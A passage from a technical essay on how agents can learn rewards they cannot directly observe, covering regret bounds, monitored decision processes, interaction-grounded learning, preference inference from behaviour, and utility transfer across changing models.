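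D₁ and D₂ measure the variety of possible reward functions. D₁ describes how quickly the number of distinguishable reward functions grows as we compare them more finely. D₂ is roughly the number of states the agent may have to check before it can predict the rewards of the rest. If the robot's only doubt about reward is which metal is heavier, there are two possible reward functions and checking one well-chosen state is enough to tell them apart, so D₁ is 0 and D₂ is 1.

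The cube root comes from balancing two losses. Let N = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about, and leave out the logarithm, D₁ and D₂. A check takes up to t steps on average and may leave the agent in a bad position, which costs it up to τ more. It makes about one check every T steps, so checking costs around (τ + t)/T per step. Over N steps it makes about N/T checks, and an estimate based on that many has an error of around √(T/N). The two losses are equal when

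T = ∛[ (τ + t)² · N ]

If τ + t is 10 and N is a million, T is about 460 and each loss is about 0.02 per step. If N is a billion, T is about 4,600 and each loss is about 0.002 per step. Apart from the logarithm, total regret over N steps therefore grows as N^(2/3), the rate for hard partial-monitoring games.

The robot may also have to learn how its arms work, but the bound has no term for learning the transition probabilities. This part of the regret shrinks faster than the rest, in proportion to √(1 − γ) up to a logarithmic factor, so it disappears from the limiting formula. Kosoy warns that it may still be significant in practice, because a realistic model can have exponentially many states.

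### What the bound requires

Theorem 2 requires the agent to see the state, so it doesn't cover Clippy, who can't see into the box, or Alice, who can't see the village. Kosoy chose this simpler case to avoid the technical difficulties of hidden states, and hoped to treat POMDPs in a later essay.

The agent also needs an experiment with a bounded expected length, and some instrumental rewards don't have one. Suppose a screen shows heads or tails each minute, and the reward is 1/k if the first tails comes in minute k. To estimate this reward with bounded scores, the agent must still be watching in minute k with probability at least c/k, for some fixed c > 0. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so if the screen only ever shows heads, the expected length of the experiment is infinite. Kosoy proves that a suitable experiment exists when the influence of later observations on the reward shrinks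 geometrically, as it does if the reward is 1/2ᵏ.

Finally, τ must be finite, which rules out traps, including death. If a living agent can earn 1 at every step and a dead one earns 0, the difference in total reward between starting alive and starting dead is 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The algorithm would also be dangerous to run where traps exist, because the agent might draw a hypothesis under which a fatal action is best.

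### Death and self-sacrifice

The bodyguard robot has a further problem, which is that an instrumental reward can't depend on what happens after the robot dies. If we give up on learnability, a hypothesis can include many dead states with different rewards, but we then have no regret bound.

Kosoy instead proposes an outside adviser, an idea from *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which the agent can hand decisions to the adviser. The agent avoids every trap the adviser knows about and converges to the policy that is best given the adviser's beliefs, even if the adviser couldn't have worked out that policy alone. To allow for death, Kosoy divides the states of each hypothesis into living and dead ones. Death is permanent, and the agent's actions have no effect after it. Only the rewards in living states need to be instrumental, and the agent must have a safe way to estimate them.

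If the adviser responds to a request by shutting the agent down, and some admissible reward function recommends this, the agent will help with its own shutdown. Kosoy speculates that human self-sacrifice may work similarly, with society as the adviser. This could explain why one person would die for others, but not why humanity as a whole would, since it would have nobody to advise it. An agent that follows such advice has to trust it, because it can't test what happens after its own death.

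### Paying a fixed price to see the reward

Kosoy allows experiments of many kinds and lengths. *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 workshop paper by David Krueger and colleagues, allows only one, in which the agent takes a fixed penalty and immediately sees the reward. In the paper's basic problem, an agent chooses one of K options at each of n steps, and its regret includes both the reward it loses by choosing badly and all the penalties it takes.

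The best strategy is to pay to see the reward at every step for a while and then never again. An agent that doesn't pay learns nothing, so at the next step it has the same information and less time to use anything new it might learn. If paying wasn't worthwhile before, it can't be worthwhile now. Kosoy's algorithm never stops checking, so the robot would keep weighing balls at the same average interval long after it was sure which metal was heavier.

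The difficulty is deciding when to stop checking the reward. An agent that considers one check at a time tends to stop too early. Suppose it knows that one option earns 0.5 on average, while the other has succeeded in three of ten trials. With a uniform prior on the second option's success rate, its estimate is 0.33. Another success would raise the estimate only to 0.38, so a single check can't change the agent's choice and appears worthless. Five successes in a row would raise the estimate to 0.53 and change the choice. An exact calculation has to allow for all such sequences, which takes on the order of n^(2K) operations for K options and n time steps, or 10¹⁶ for two options and 10,000 time steps.

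*Active Reinforcement Learning* proposes a rule of thumb instead. The agent estimates how many times in a row it would need to observe the reward of its second-best option for that option's estimated value to match the best one's. It keeps observing as long as the total penalty for that many observations is below a fixed multiple of the regret it expects if it commits to an option now. In simulations, this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it was more robust to changes in the penalty.

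An agent that moves between states can also save money by not paying to see rewards that can't affect its decisions. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a player has no reason to pay to learn what that position is worth. In one test environment, shaped like a long Y, the agent has to walk up the stem, so it should pay to see only the rewards at the two tips. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes the opposite case, where the path forks early and the agent should look at every reward because they all bear on its first choice. In both cases the agent can learn the layout without paying, and it may do best to learn the layout before looking at rewards.

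The fixed-price problem has worst-case regret of order n^(2/3). Kosoy's setting includes this problem as a special case, so no algorithm can achieve a better exponent than the one in Kosoy's bound on every problem in that setting.

### Monitored decision processes

In many real settings, an agent can't always check its reward just by accepting a penalty. The owner may be out, a sensor may be broken, or the agent may have to cross the house and press a button before it can see any rewards. The monitored decision processes of Parisi and colleagues cover all of these cases.

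The environment and the monitor each have their own states, actions and reward. The environment's reward is rᵉ, and the monitor's reward, rᵐ, may be a penalty for using it. At each step the agent sees both states and chooses an action for each process. It then sees rᵐ, along with either rᵉ or a blank, depending on the monitor's state and the agent's monitor action. The agent must maximise the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, including every rᵉ it didn't see.

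Events in the environment can change the monitor, as when the agent presses the button, but the monitor can't change rᵉ. So once the agent has seen the reward for an action in some state, it can store an estimate and use it when the monitor is off.

Monitored processes are more restrictive than Kosoy's setting in one way, because the agent can learn about a reward only by seeing it. Kosoy's robot can weigh a ball to find out whether gold belongs in the bin for heavy balls. In a monitored process, the robot would have to put gold in that bin while the monitor was on. Likewise, Alice could learn nothing about the nets from her letters, however closely the two were connected.

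An agent that keeps exploring can learn the optimal policy in the long run if it can see every reward at least sometimes. Kazemipour and colleagues think this condition is too strict for real tasks, because sensors have limited coverage and supervisors are not always available.

Optimism is a common way to make an agent explore. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of anything the agent has rarely tried. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) point out in *Beyond Optimism* that when some rewards are hidden, an optimistic agent may settle on poor behaviour without resolving its uncertainty. If the agent can never see a particular reward, it never gets the evidence that would reduce the bonus, so it may return to the same place forever.

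### Planning for the worst hidden rewards

Kazemipour and colleagues group all the processes that an agent could never tell apart. The processes in a group have the same states, actions, transitions and monitor, and differ only in rewards that the agent can never see. If there are no such rewards, the group contains only the true process.

Each hidden reward could lie anywhere between a known minimum and maximum. In one process in the group, every hidden reward is at the minimum. Every policy does at least as well in the other processes, so the agent can find the policy with the best worst-case performance by planning for this process alone. Kazemipour and colleagues call that policy *minimax-optimal*. When no reward is permanently hidden, it is the optimal policy.

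This shortcut relies on treating the hidden rewards as unrelated. Suppose the agent knows that one of two actions with hidden rewards earns 1 and the other earns 0, while a third action always earns 0.4. If it assumes the worst about each action separately, it values those two actions at 0 and takes the third. But it could toss a coin to choose between those two and get an expected reward of 0.5, whichever one earns 1. The shortcut can therefore be more cautious than maximising the guaranteed expected reward requires.

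Pessimism also discourages the agent from looking at rewards that it could see. If looking carries any penalty, the worst case is that the agent takes the penalty and finds a snake, so it would do better not to look. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent alternate between two kinds of episode.

In an *optimise* episode, the agent follows the policy that currently looks best. It assumes that any reward it has never seen has the minimum value, and it adds bonuses of the form β/√n to its other estimates, where n is the number of relevant observations.

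In an *observe* episode, the agent ignores the task and tries to see rewards that it hasn't seen before. If it has tried an action n times without seeing the reward, it uses

1 − e^(−β/n)

as an upper limit on the probability of seeing it next time. At this probability, n failures in a row would have a chance of e^(−β). With β = 3, that chance is about 5%, and the limit falls from 0.26 after 10 failures to 0.03 after 100. The agent gradually loses interest in rewards that it probably can't see, but never rules them out completely.

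Kazemipour and colleagues analyse a version in which all the observe episodes come at the start. In practice, they spread them out, so that the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

They prove that, with high probability, the policy is within ε of the best guarantee at all but about

|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the monitor works one time in twenty instead of every time, the bound is twenty times larger. Kazemipour and colleagues show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The other factors make the bound useless as a forecast, because with γ = 0.99 the term 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is ten billion.

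### The benchmark results

Kazemipour and colleagues compared their algorithm with the one from *Beyond Optimism*, which tries to visit every combination of state and action. They used 48 benchmarks, mostly small grid worlds, with various monitors. Their algorithm did significantly better on 43 and about as well on the other five. The results show that it finds visible rewards efficiently, but none of the benchmarks has a permanently hidden reward, so they don't test whether pessimism about hidden rewards is wise.

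Another environment, Bottleneck, does test pessimism. The reward is 1 for the treasure, 0.1 for gold and −10 for a snake, and the agent can never see the reward in certain cells. The new algorithm learned to reach the treasure while avoiding those cells, even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. When Kazemipour and colleagues also told the agent in advance how this monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

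The older algorithm began with random guesses about the hidden cells and received no feedback to correct them, so it kept walking through those cells. It can also learn to avoid them if its initial guesses are pessimistic. That worst-case assumption was correct in this test because each hidden cell carried a penalty of 10. If the cells had been harmless, avoiding them would have made the route longer or left its length unchanged.

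The new algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state, so it works only when the agent can list all its states. Mohammedalamen and Bowling study monitored processes with function approximation, in which an agent estimates the value of one state partly from its experience of similar ones. Such an agent might learn in a monitored kitchen that spills are bad, then avoid them in a hallway where nobody ever watches. It would have to assume that spills are just as bad in the hallway, which it could never check.

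### The snake and the treasure

In the example where going left leads to either a snake or a treasure, and the agent can never see which, a worst-case agent always goes up to the gold. Suppose the snake is worth −1, the gold 0.5 and the treasure 1. An agent that maximises expected utility, and gives the treasure a probability of p, values going left at

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

This is more than 0.5 when p is above 0.75. Below that, both agents choose the gold.

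The worst-case agent takes the gold and is sure of getting 0.5. At p = 0.8, the other agent goes left and expects 0.6, but if there is a snake, it gets 1.5 less than the gold every time. Nothing it sees can change p. Suppose it faces many such choices and gives the treasure a probability of 0.8 each time, but the treasure is there only half the time. It will then average 0 instead of 0.5 and never find out.

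The worst-case agent, however, ignores p. If p is 0.99, going left has an expected value of 0.98, so the agent gives up 0.48 by choosing the gold. It would still choose the gold if the treasure were worth 1,000. It acts as an expected-utility agent would if certain of the snake, but it has no evidence to justify that certainty.

Minimizing worst-case regret leads to yet another policy. If the agent goes left with probability q, its expected regret is 0.5(1 − q) when the treasure is there and 1.5q when the snake is. The larger of these is smallest at q = 0.25, where both are 0.375. An agent following this rule therefore goes left a quarter of the time, whatever probabilities it assigns to the treasure and the snake.

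The case for using p depends on where p came from. If other people have opened many similar doors and recorded what they found, ignoring their records would be wasteful. But if p comes only from how the agent's designers happened to weight its hypotheses, a value of 0.8 is a weak reason to risk the snake.

The worst-case rule still needs some prior beliefs, because the agent has to decide which outcomes are possible. If it thought the worst thing on the left was a silver coin worth 0.6, it would always go left. If it then came to believe there was a one-in-a-million chance of a snake there, it would never go left.

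## Assumptions that make hidden utility inferable

Most of the agents discussed so far could check their reward at least sometimes, even if checking carried a penalty. An agent that never observes its reward can still learn about it if an assumption ties the reward to something it does observe, such as a person's reactions or choices. The assumption then serves as p(ψ | θ), the part of the prior that connects predictions to utility. Data can sometimes contradict what such an assumption implies about observations, but not what it implies about which outcomes are good.

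### Learning from reactions without labels

Suppose a smart speaker has ten possible answers to each request, and only one is right. Its owner never rates the answers, but she hums or clicks her tongue after each one, and the speaker doesn't know which sound means approval. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) study this kind of problem in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*. In each round, the learner sees a context (the request), chooses an action (the answer) and receives feedback (the sound). The round also has a reward of 1 or 0, which the learner never sees.

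They assume that, once we know the reward, the feedback tells us nothing more about the context or the action. The owner reacts to every right answer in the same way, whatever she asked and whatever the speaker said, and likewise to every wrong answer. Suppose she hums after 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a policy is right a fraction V of the time, she hums with probability

0.9V + 0.2(1 − V) = 0.2 + 0.7V

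The share of hums rises linearly with V, so the speaker can rank its policies by counting hums, without knowing 0.9 and 0.2. It could not do this if her reaction also depended on the speaker's answer. For example, if she hummed along whenever it played music, always playing music would look like an excellent policy.

The speaker still has to find out whether to count hums or clicks. It uses a *decoder* ψ, which assigns each kind of feedback a number between 0 and 1 as a guess at the reward. Let Δψ be the average decoded reward after right answers minus the average after wrong ones. If the decoder gives hums 1 and clicks 0, Δψ is 0.7, and if it does the opposite, Δψ is −0.7. The learner chooses a policy π and a decoder together, so as to beat random guessing by as much as possible:

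V(π, ψ) − V(random, ψ) = [V(π) − V(random)] · Δψ

The learner can estimate the decoded values on the left-hand side from its data. The right-hand side follows from the independence assumption and contains the true values.

The product on the right is positive for a good policy with the correct decoder, but also for a bad policy with the reversed one. Random guessing is right 10% of the time. With the correct decoder, a perfect policy scores (1 − 0.1) × 0.7 = 0.63. With the reversed decoder, the highest-scoring policy gets every answer wrong and scores (0 − 0.1) × (−0.7) = 0.07. The learner therefore chooses the correct decoder. If there were only two possible answers, both scores would be 0.35 and the learner couldn't choose between the decoders.

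The further assumption that random actions usually fail breaks the tie. If instead nine of the ten answers were fine and one were offensive, random guessing would succeed 90% of the time, so the two scores would swap and the learner would give the offensive answer every time.

More data would not reveal the mistake. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran et al., 2022) points out that every environment has a counterpart in which each success is a failure and the reactions to success and failure are swapped. The two environments are prediction-equivalent, so the learner would observe the same data in both.

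Data can sometimes contradict the independence assumption. If the assumption holds, the feedback after any context and action is a mixture of the same two patterns, one for success and one for failure. With only hums and clicks, any data would fit the assumption. If the owner can also stay silent, the frequencies of the three responses might vary in a way that no mixture of two patterns allows. But even when the data fit, they don't confirm that the patterns stand for right and wrong answers. If the owner hums at funny answers, the data will fit just as well, and the speaker will learn to give funny answers.

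When both assumptions hold, Xie and colleagues prove that the policy learned from n rounds falls short of the best policy by at most 2ε/Δψ\*, where Δψ\* is the value of Δψ for the best decoder and ε shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The bound applies only once the learner has enough data to rule out the reversed solution. With K actions, this takes about 2K²/η² rounds of random choices, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where η is the guaranteed margin by which the correct solution beats the reversed one. The proof allows for the worst possible reversed decoder, with Δψ = −1, so for the speaker η is 0.63 − 0.1 = 0.53 and the random choices last about 700 rounds. Total regret over T rounds then grows as T^(2/3), the same rate as for an orchard with a costly laboratory test.

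In Xie and colleagues' experiment, a learner had to identify handwritten digits. It received an image of a handwritten 1 after a correct answer and a 0 after a wrong one, with no indication of which image meant the answer was correct. After training on 60,000 examples, it identified 82.2% of new digits correctly. A learner trained on the reward for each answer reached 85.6%, and one trained on the correct labels reached 90.6%.

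In that experiment, the learner could also have sorted the feedback into two groups without considering its own actions, but this does not work in general. Xie and colleagues describe ten environments, one for each digit. In environment 3, for example, a correct answer produces a picture of a 3 and a wrong answer produces one of the other nine digits at random. If the learner guesses at random, it sees each digit a tenth of the time in all ten environments, so it can only work out which digit signals success by looking at how the pictures depend on its actions.

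### When reactions depend on the action or the person

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In 2022, Xie and colleagues considered feedback that only repeats the context and the action. If the reward depends only on them, the feedback contains all the relevant information, but the learner can't tell how the reward depends on it. Whenever an algorithm succeeds in one environment, it fails in another that produces the same data.

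They then weaken the original assumption by letting the feedback depend on the action as well as the reward. In their example, a person imagines a number and a computer tries to guess it from a brain scan. When the computer displays its guess, the next scan reflects both the number on the screen and the person's judgement of whether it matches.

The 2021 method can fail badly here. Suppose the learner must name a number from 1 to 10, and the feedback is its guess, plus 1 if the guess was right (with 11 counting as 1). A policy of always guessing 1 receives the feedback "1" nine times in ten, while random guessing receives it one time in ten. A decoder that treats "1" as success scores this useless policy highly. The perfect policy receives all ten numbers equally often, as random guessing does, so no decoder scores it above random guessing.

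The new method learns a separate decoder for each action. Each decoder has its own ambiguity to resolve, so the learner must be given in advance, for every action, a policy under which that action mostly fails or mostly succeeds. In simulated brain scans with three possible numbers and 1% noise, the new method was correct 89% of the time, while the old one stayed at chance, around 33%. With 10% noise, the new method's accuracy fell to 64%. On 271 standard classification problems, it averaged 36%, compared with 16% for the old method and 58% for a learner that observed the reward. The old method did worse than always giving the same answer, which ignores the context and scored 25%.

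Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, return to the original assumption and use it to search for a decoder. Their method favours decoders for which the feedback carries little information about the context and action once we know the decoded reward. This makes better use of the assumption but still relies on it being true.

Different people may also express the same opinion differently. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, consider systems that recommend articles or images. Such systems usually treat clicks as reward, although a study cited in the paper found that readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Maghakian and colleagues allow users to differ in how they show satisfaction, but assume that each user shows it in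 the same way for all content.

Their learner infers which action it took from the user's reaction. Suppose it shows a user one of ten articles at random, and she would enjoy only one of them. Before she reacts, the probability that she saw any given article is 0.1. If she reacts as she does to articles she enjoys, the probability that she saw the one she would enjoy rises to 1. If she reacts as she does to the others, the probability for each of those nine rises to about 0.11. Maghakian and colleagues prove that when a user is indifferent to most content, an indifferent reaction can at most double an article's probability. The learner can therefore infer that a reaction that more than doubles an article's probability expresses a strong opinion.

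But a strong opinion may be negative. On data from an image service with hundreds of millions of users, a learner that assumed only two states, satisfied and not satisfied, increased dislikes by about 34% compared with the service's hand-designed reward. Like signs of satisfaction, dislikes are rare and depend on what the user sees, so the learner mistook some of them for success. Maghakian and colleagues fixed this by adding a third state for dissatisfaction and specifying that one signal is never positive, information the learner needed to work out what the other signals meant. The result was then statistically indistinguishable from the hand-designed reward.

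Maghakian and colleagues gave no regret bound. In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) proved the first regret bound for feedback of this type, and it again grows as T^(2/3). They require that the rewards of the K actions sum to less than K/2 in every context, and that the best action succeeds often enough to stand out. On average, their reward estimate never exceeds the true reward, and it equals the true reward for the best action, so the policy that maximises the estimate also maximises the true reward. In their digit experiment, the learner saw a picture of the digit after the correct one if it answered correctly, and of the digit before the correct one if it didn't. It reached 90% accuracy on new digits.

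*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to tasks with several steps, such as a conversation in which the user reacts only at the end. Its regret bound grows as T^(3/4), because the learner must also learn how to reach each final state often enough to study the reactions there. In a test with two-turn restaurant and film bookings, the average reward rose to 0.95 out of a possible 1.

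A conversation with several steps can reach a state in which every available answer is equally good or bad, for instance because the system can only reply "I don't know". The user's reaction then doesn't depend on the answer, so the learner can't decode it. Zhang and colleagues show that the learner must know the value of such states in advance, and suggest that the designer set it, perhaps to 0. If the designer set it to 0.5 and the true value were 0, the learner would keep steering users towards these states rather than towards conversations that succeed 40% of the time.

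### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The evidence might be another person's actions rather than reactions to the agent's actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually assumes that the person acts at least roughly in line with their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the observer can infer without that assumption.

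Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair fits the evidence if p(R) is the policy the person follows. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action.

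This does not help. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, since a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. In our earlier notation, the policy is θ and the planner-reward pair is ψ, so even perfect knowledge of θ leaves the relative odds of the pairs that fit it at their prior values.

Suppose Alice gives to the malaria charity whenever its last letter contained photographs, and to the hospital whenever the letter was plain. An observer could credit her with any of three reward functions:

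| Last letter | Gift | R | −R | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Charity (her choice) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Photographs | Hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain | Charity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain | Hospital (her choice) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If Alice maximises R, she picks the gift worth 1 each time. If she minimises −R, she picks the same gift, which is now worth −1. If she cares about nothing and follows a fixed rule that selects this gift, she picks it too. All three accounts predict her behaviour perfectly, but an assistant trying to help her would support her choices under the first and reverse them under the second. Under the third, nothing the assistant did would matter to her.

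Preferring the simplest pair, as scientists often do with rival theories, does little to help choose between the three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. From the simplest pair that fits Alice, we can compute her policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three. Each of the three is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest of all the pairs that fit, including the true one.

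The true pair is probably much longer because it has to specify how Alice's biases work, and these can be oddly particular. In one cited experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If describing such details takes 100 bits more than describing the fixed rule, a prior that halves with each extra bit favours the fixed rule by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Even if the observer found the true pair, reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward would give another pair of almost the same length with the opposite preferences.

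Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge two weaknesses in this argument. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair is very short. They therefore restrict the result to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Second, their claim that the true pair is complex is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and that thousands of years of work have produced no simple formula. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

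People judge each other's preferences all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals and which kinds of mistake are likely, and that people can't have learned these from observation alone. Asking people what they want does not remove the need for such assumptions, because their answers are also behaviour to be interpreted and can change with the order of the questions.

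### What behaviour identifies once the planner is known

If the observer assumes a particular planner, behaviour becomes much more informative. A common choice is *noisy rationality*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the action's value to the person, counting its later consequences, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. The odds between two actions are then

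P(a) / P(b) = e^(β[Q(a) − Q(b)])

Suppose Alice gives to the charity in 66.5% of years, gives to the hospital in 24.5%, and keeps her money in 9%. Each option is about e (2.7) times as likely as the next, so the two gaps in value are equal. Even without knowing β, the observer can conclude that the value she places on giving to the hospital is halfway between the values she places on the other two options. The observer can't learn the size of the gaps without β, but doesn't need it to rank the options or compare gambles between them.

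When choices have later consequences, the same behaviour fits a wider range of reward functions. We can assign any number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long sequence of moves, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. This changes the total for every course of action from that state by the same amount, so a noisily rational person makes the same choices as before. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, it has to include the average of the added term, which depends on where each action leads. Watching the same person in places where actions lead elsewhere can then rule out some of these alternatives. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this in 2016 for people who act optimally. As Armstrong and Mindermann report, observing such a person under all possible dynamics determines the reward except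 for its scale and zero point.

Data can also contradict noisy rationality, which implies, for example, that if the hospital closed, the odds between giving to the charity and keeping the money would stay the same. But a person with values −Q and a negative β would pass all the same tests as a person with values Q and a positive β. So data can support the form of the planner, but we still have to assume that people tend to choose what they prefer.

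If the assumption of noisy rationality is wrong in a systematic way, more observation makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer. Someone who wants to stop smoking but lights a cigarette every morning would look to this observer like someone who wants to smoke, and each further cigarette would count as more evidence.

### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

The observer may not need to see the behaviour. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, note that people have usually already arranged the places where a robot will work to suit themselves. A robot that pursues only its stated reward gives no weight to anything the designer forgot to mention, such as a vase in its path, but the state of the room when it arrives can provide some of the missing information about what people want.

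*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is untrodden, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. Shah and colleagues formalise this by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state s:

P(s | R) = Σ P(past | R), summed over pasts that end in s

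Suppose people have crossed the room ten times, and that anyone who steps on the carpet leaves a mark. If they didn't care about the carpet and stepped on it half the time, the probability that it would still be clean is 1/1,024. If they cared and stepped on it only 5% of the time, the probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. The clean carpet therefore favours the hypothesis that they cared by a factor of about 600.

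Shah and colleagues model the people in these imagined pasts with a version of noisy rationality. They tested the method in small simulated environments built to show its properties, and found that it could infer both which side effects to avoid and how people like their surroundings arranged.

The method makes assumptions about history as well as about planners. Someone might have laid the carpet that morning, or nobody might have used the room. A robot that wrongly assumed ten crossings would then protect a carpet that nobody minds it walking on. The robot could check such facts by looking for wear on the paved path or asking when the carpet arrived. But it couldn't tell from such evidence whether people kept off the carpet because they wanted it clean, because people who wanted it dirty and reliably did the opposite of what they wanted would have left the room in the same state.

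### Measuring regret against the user's knowledge

Kosoy used the term *subjective learnability* for the 2019 suggestion of judging a system against an agent with its user's knowledge. If π is the system's policy, its subjective regret is

max E_user[U(π′)] − E_user[U(π)], with the maximum over all policies π′

Both expectations use the user's beliefs and the user's utility function.

Suppose again that the charity's letters carry no information. Alice thinks there is a 30% chance that the nets arrive, so by her beliefs a gift to the charity is worth 0.3 and one to the hospital 0.4. A system that starts from even odds would give to the charity, with a subjective regret of 0.1 a year. If it asks Alice and believes her answer, it switches to the hospital and its subjective regret falls to zero. The system can learn Alice's opinion of the reward even though it still can't observe the reward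 itself. If the nets would have arrived, the system now loses 0.6 a year by the ordinary measure, and neither it nor Alice will find out.

Like the effective reward, this benchmark replaces the truth with an expectation, but the expectation is the user's and the system has something to learn. It learns through messages, so it needs an assumption about how messages relate to beliefs and values. Kosoy leaned towards a general communication protocol with natural-language annotations. To avoid sending harmful messages, the system would use *quantilization*, which means choosing at random among the higher-scoring options in a range of ordinary ones instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one.

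The system can test how well it predicts Alice's messages, but accurate predictions don't establish what she believes. She would send the same message if she believed 30% and said so, or if she believed 70% and always reported the opposite probability. The system might compare her words with her donations, but it would need an assumption about her planner to interpret the donations. If it misreads her, its regret could be almost zero when measured by the beliefs it attributes to her, but large when measured by her actual beliefs.

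### Physicalist superimitation

Kosoy later tried to supply the missing assumption about the planner with *physicalist superimitation*, originally called PreDCA. The system would identify its user as an agent whose choices led to the system being run, infer that agent's utility function, and pursue it with the system's greater abilities. The proposal relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory of hypotheses about which computations the physical world is running. It remains a theoretical design.

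To infer the utility function, it uses the idea that an agent is good at getting what it wants. One simple version of the criterion gives each candidate utility function U a score:

score(U) = length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the user by U − length of the shortest description of U

A high score means that the user achieves something that is easy to state but hard to do. Suppose the user's true reward function R takes 100 bits to describe, no program shorter than 400 bits pursues it as well as the user does, and the user's whole policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. Leaving out small constants, the scores are:

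| Candidate utility | Program that does as well | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| −R | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for doing exactly what the user does, otherwise 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The user does terribly under −R, so a trivial program does at least as well. If every outcome is worth zero, every program does equally well. The last candidate is hard to satisfy but just as hard to describe. The criterion therefore rejects the counterparts of all three of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs. Their simplicity prior failed because it favored short descriptions of the planner and reward together, while this criterion favors a utility function that has a short description and on which the user's performance is hard to match.

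The simple version has a flaw, which Kosoy accepts. It doesn't count computing time, so a short program can pursue any goal by searching through all possible plans. If the search takes 50 bits of code and R takes 100, the shortest program that matches the user has at most 150 bits, and the score for R falls from 300 to at most 50. Kosoy regards this version as a toy model and expects a realistic one to count computing time as well as length, so that exhaustive search would no longer look simple.

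Kosoy also conjectured that a sufficiently capable agent has an essentially unique utility function. A reader suggested altering the utility function in situations the agent's best policy never reaches, and Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture as stated. For instance, if we set the utility to 0 after an action the agent never takes, its policy is still optimal. A system that later took that action on the user's behalf would have no evidence from the user's behaviour about how much the user values the result.

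The normative assumption here is that the user is competent. Prediction can't test this assumption, because a user who wants −R and is skilled at defeating their own wishes behaves exactly like one who wants R. Such a user is implausible, but milder versions are common. If someone who wants to quit smoking is very good at finding cigarettes and bad at going without them, the criterion may well select smoking as the goal. A system that adopted this goal would find cigarettes more effectively than the smoker does.

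## What utility refers to when the model changes

Even if an agent knows its utility function, it may choose a model that doesn't contain the variable the function refers to, because it chooses models by how well they predict.

Suppose Alice hires two surveyors, who each report "nets" or "no nets" every year. Each reports "nets" half the time, and the two agree 80% of the time. In the *nets model*, a hidden fair coin decides whether the nets arrive, and each surveyor independently reports the result correctly with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8, which gives q ≈ 0.887. In the *copying model*, the first surveyor reports either answer with equal probability. The second copies that answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise reports the opposite.

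Both models give a probability of 0.4 to two reports of nets, 0.4 to two reports of no nets, and 0.1 to each kind of disagreement, so they are prediction-equivalent. But Alice cares about nets, and the copying model contains none. If she adopts it because it is easier to calculate with, her utility function has nothing to apply to. (An instrumental reward has a value in every model, so it avoids this problem.)

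Alice could keep the estimates she made with the nets model. The probability of nets is 0.984 after two reports of nets, 0.5 after a disagreement and 0.016 after two reports of no nets. But if she treats these numbers as her utility, she values forging two reports of nets as much as earning them, even though forgery delivers no nets in the nets model.

### De Blanc's procedure

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposes a general way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. Each model is a finite POMDP with a matrix Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x and one matrix A that gives the observation probabilities in each state.

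The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it. To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, for example, we can translate the state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The procedure chooses both maps to minimise the total error:

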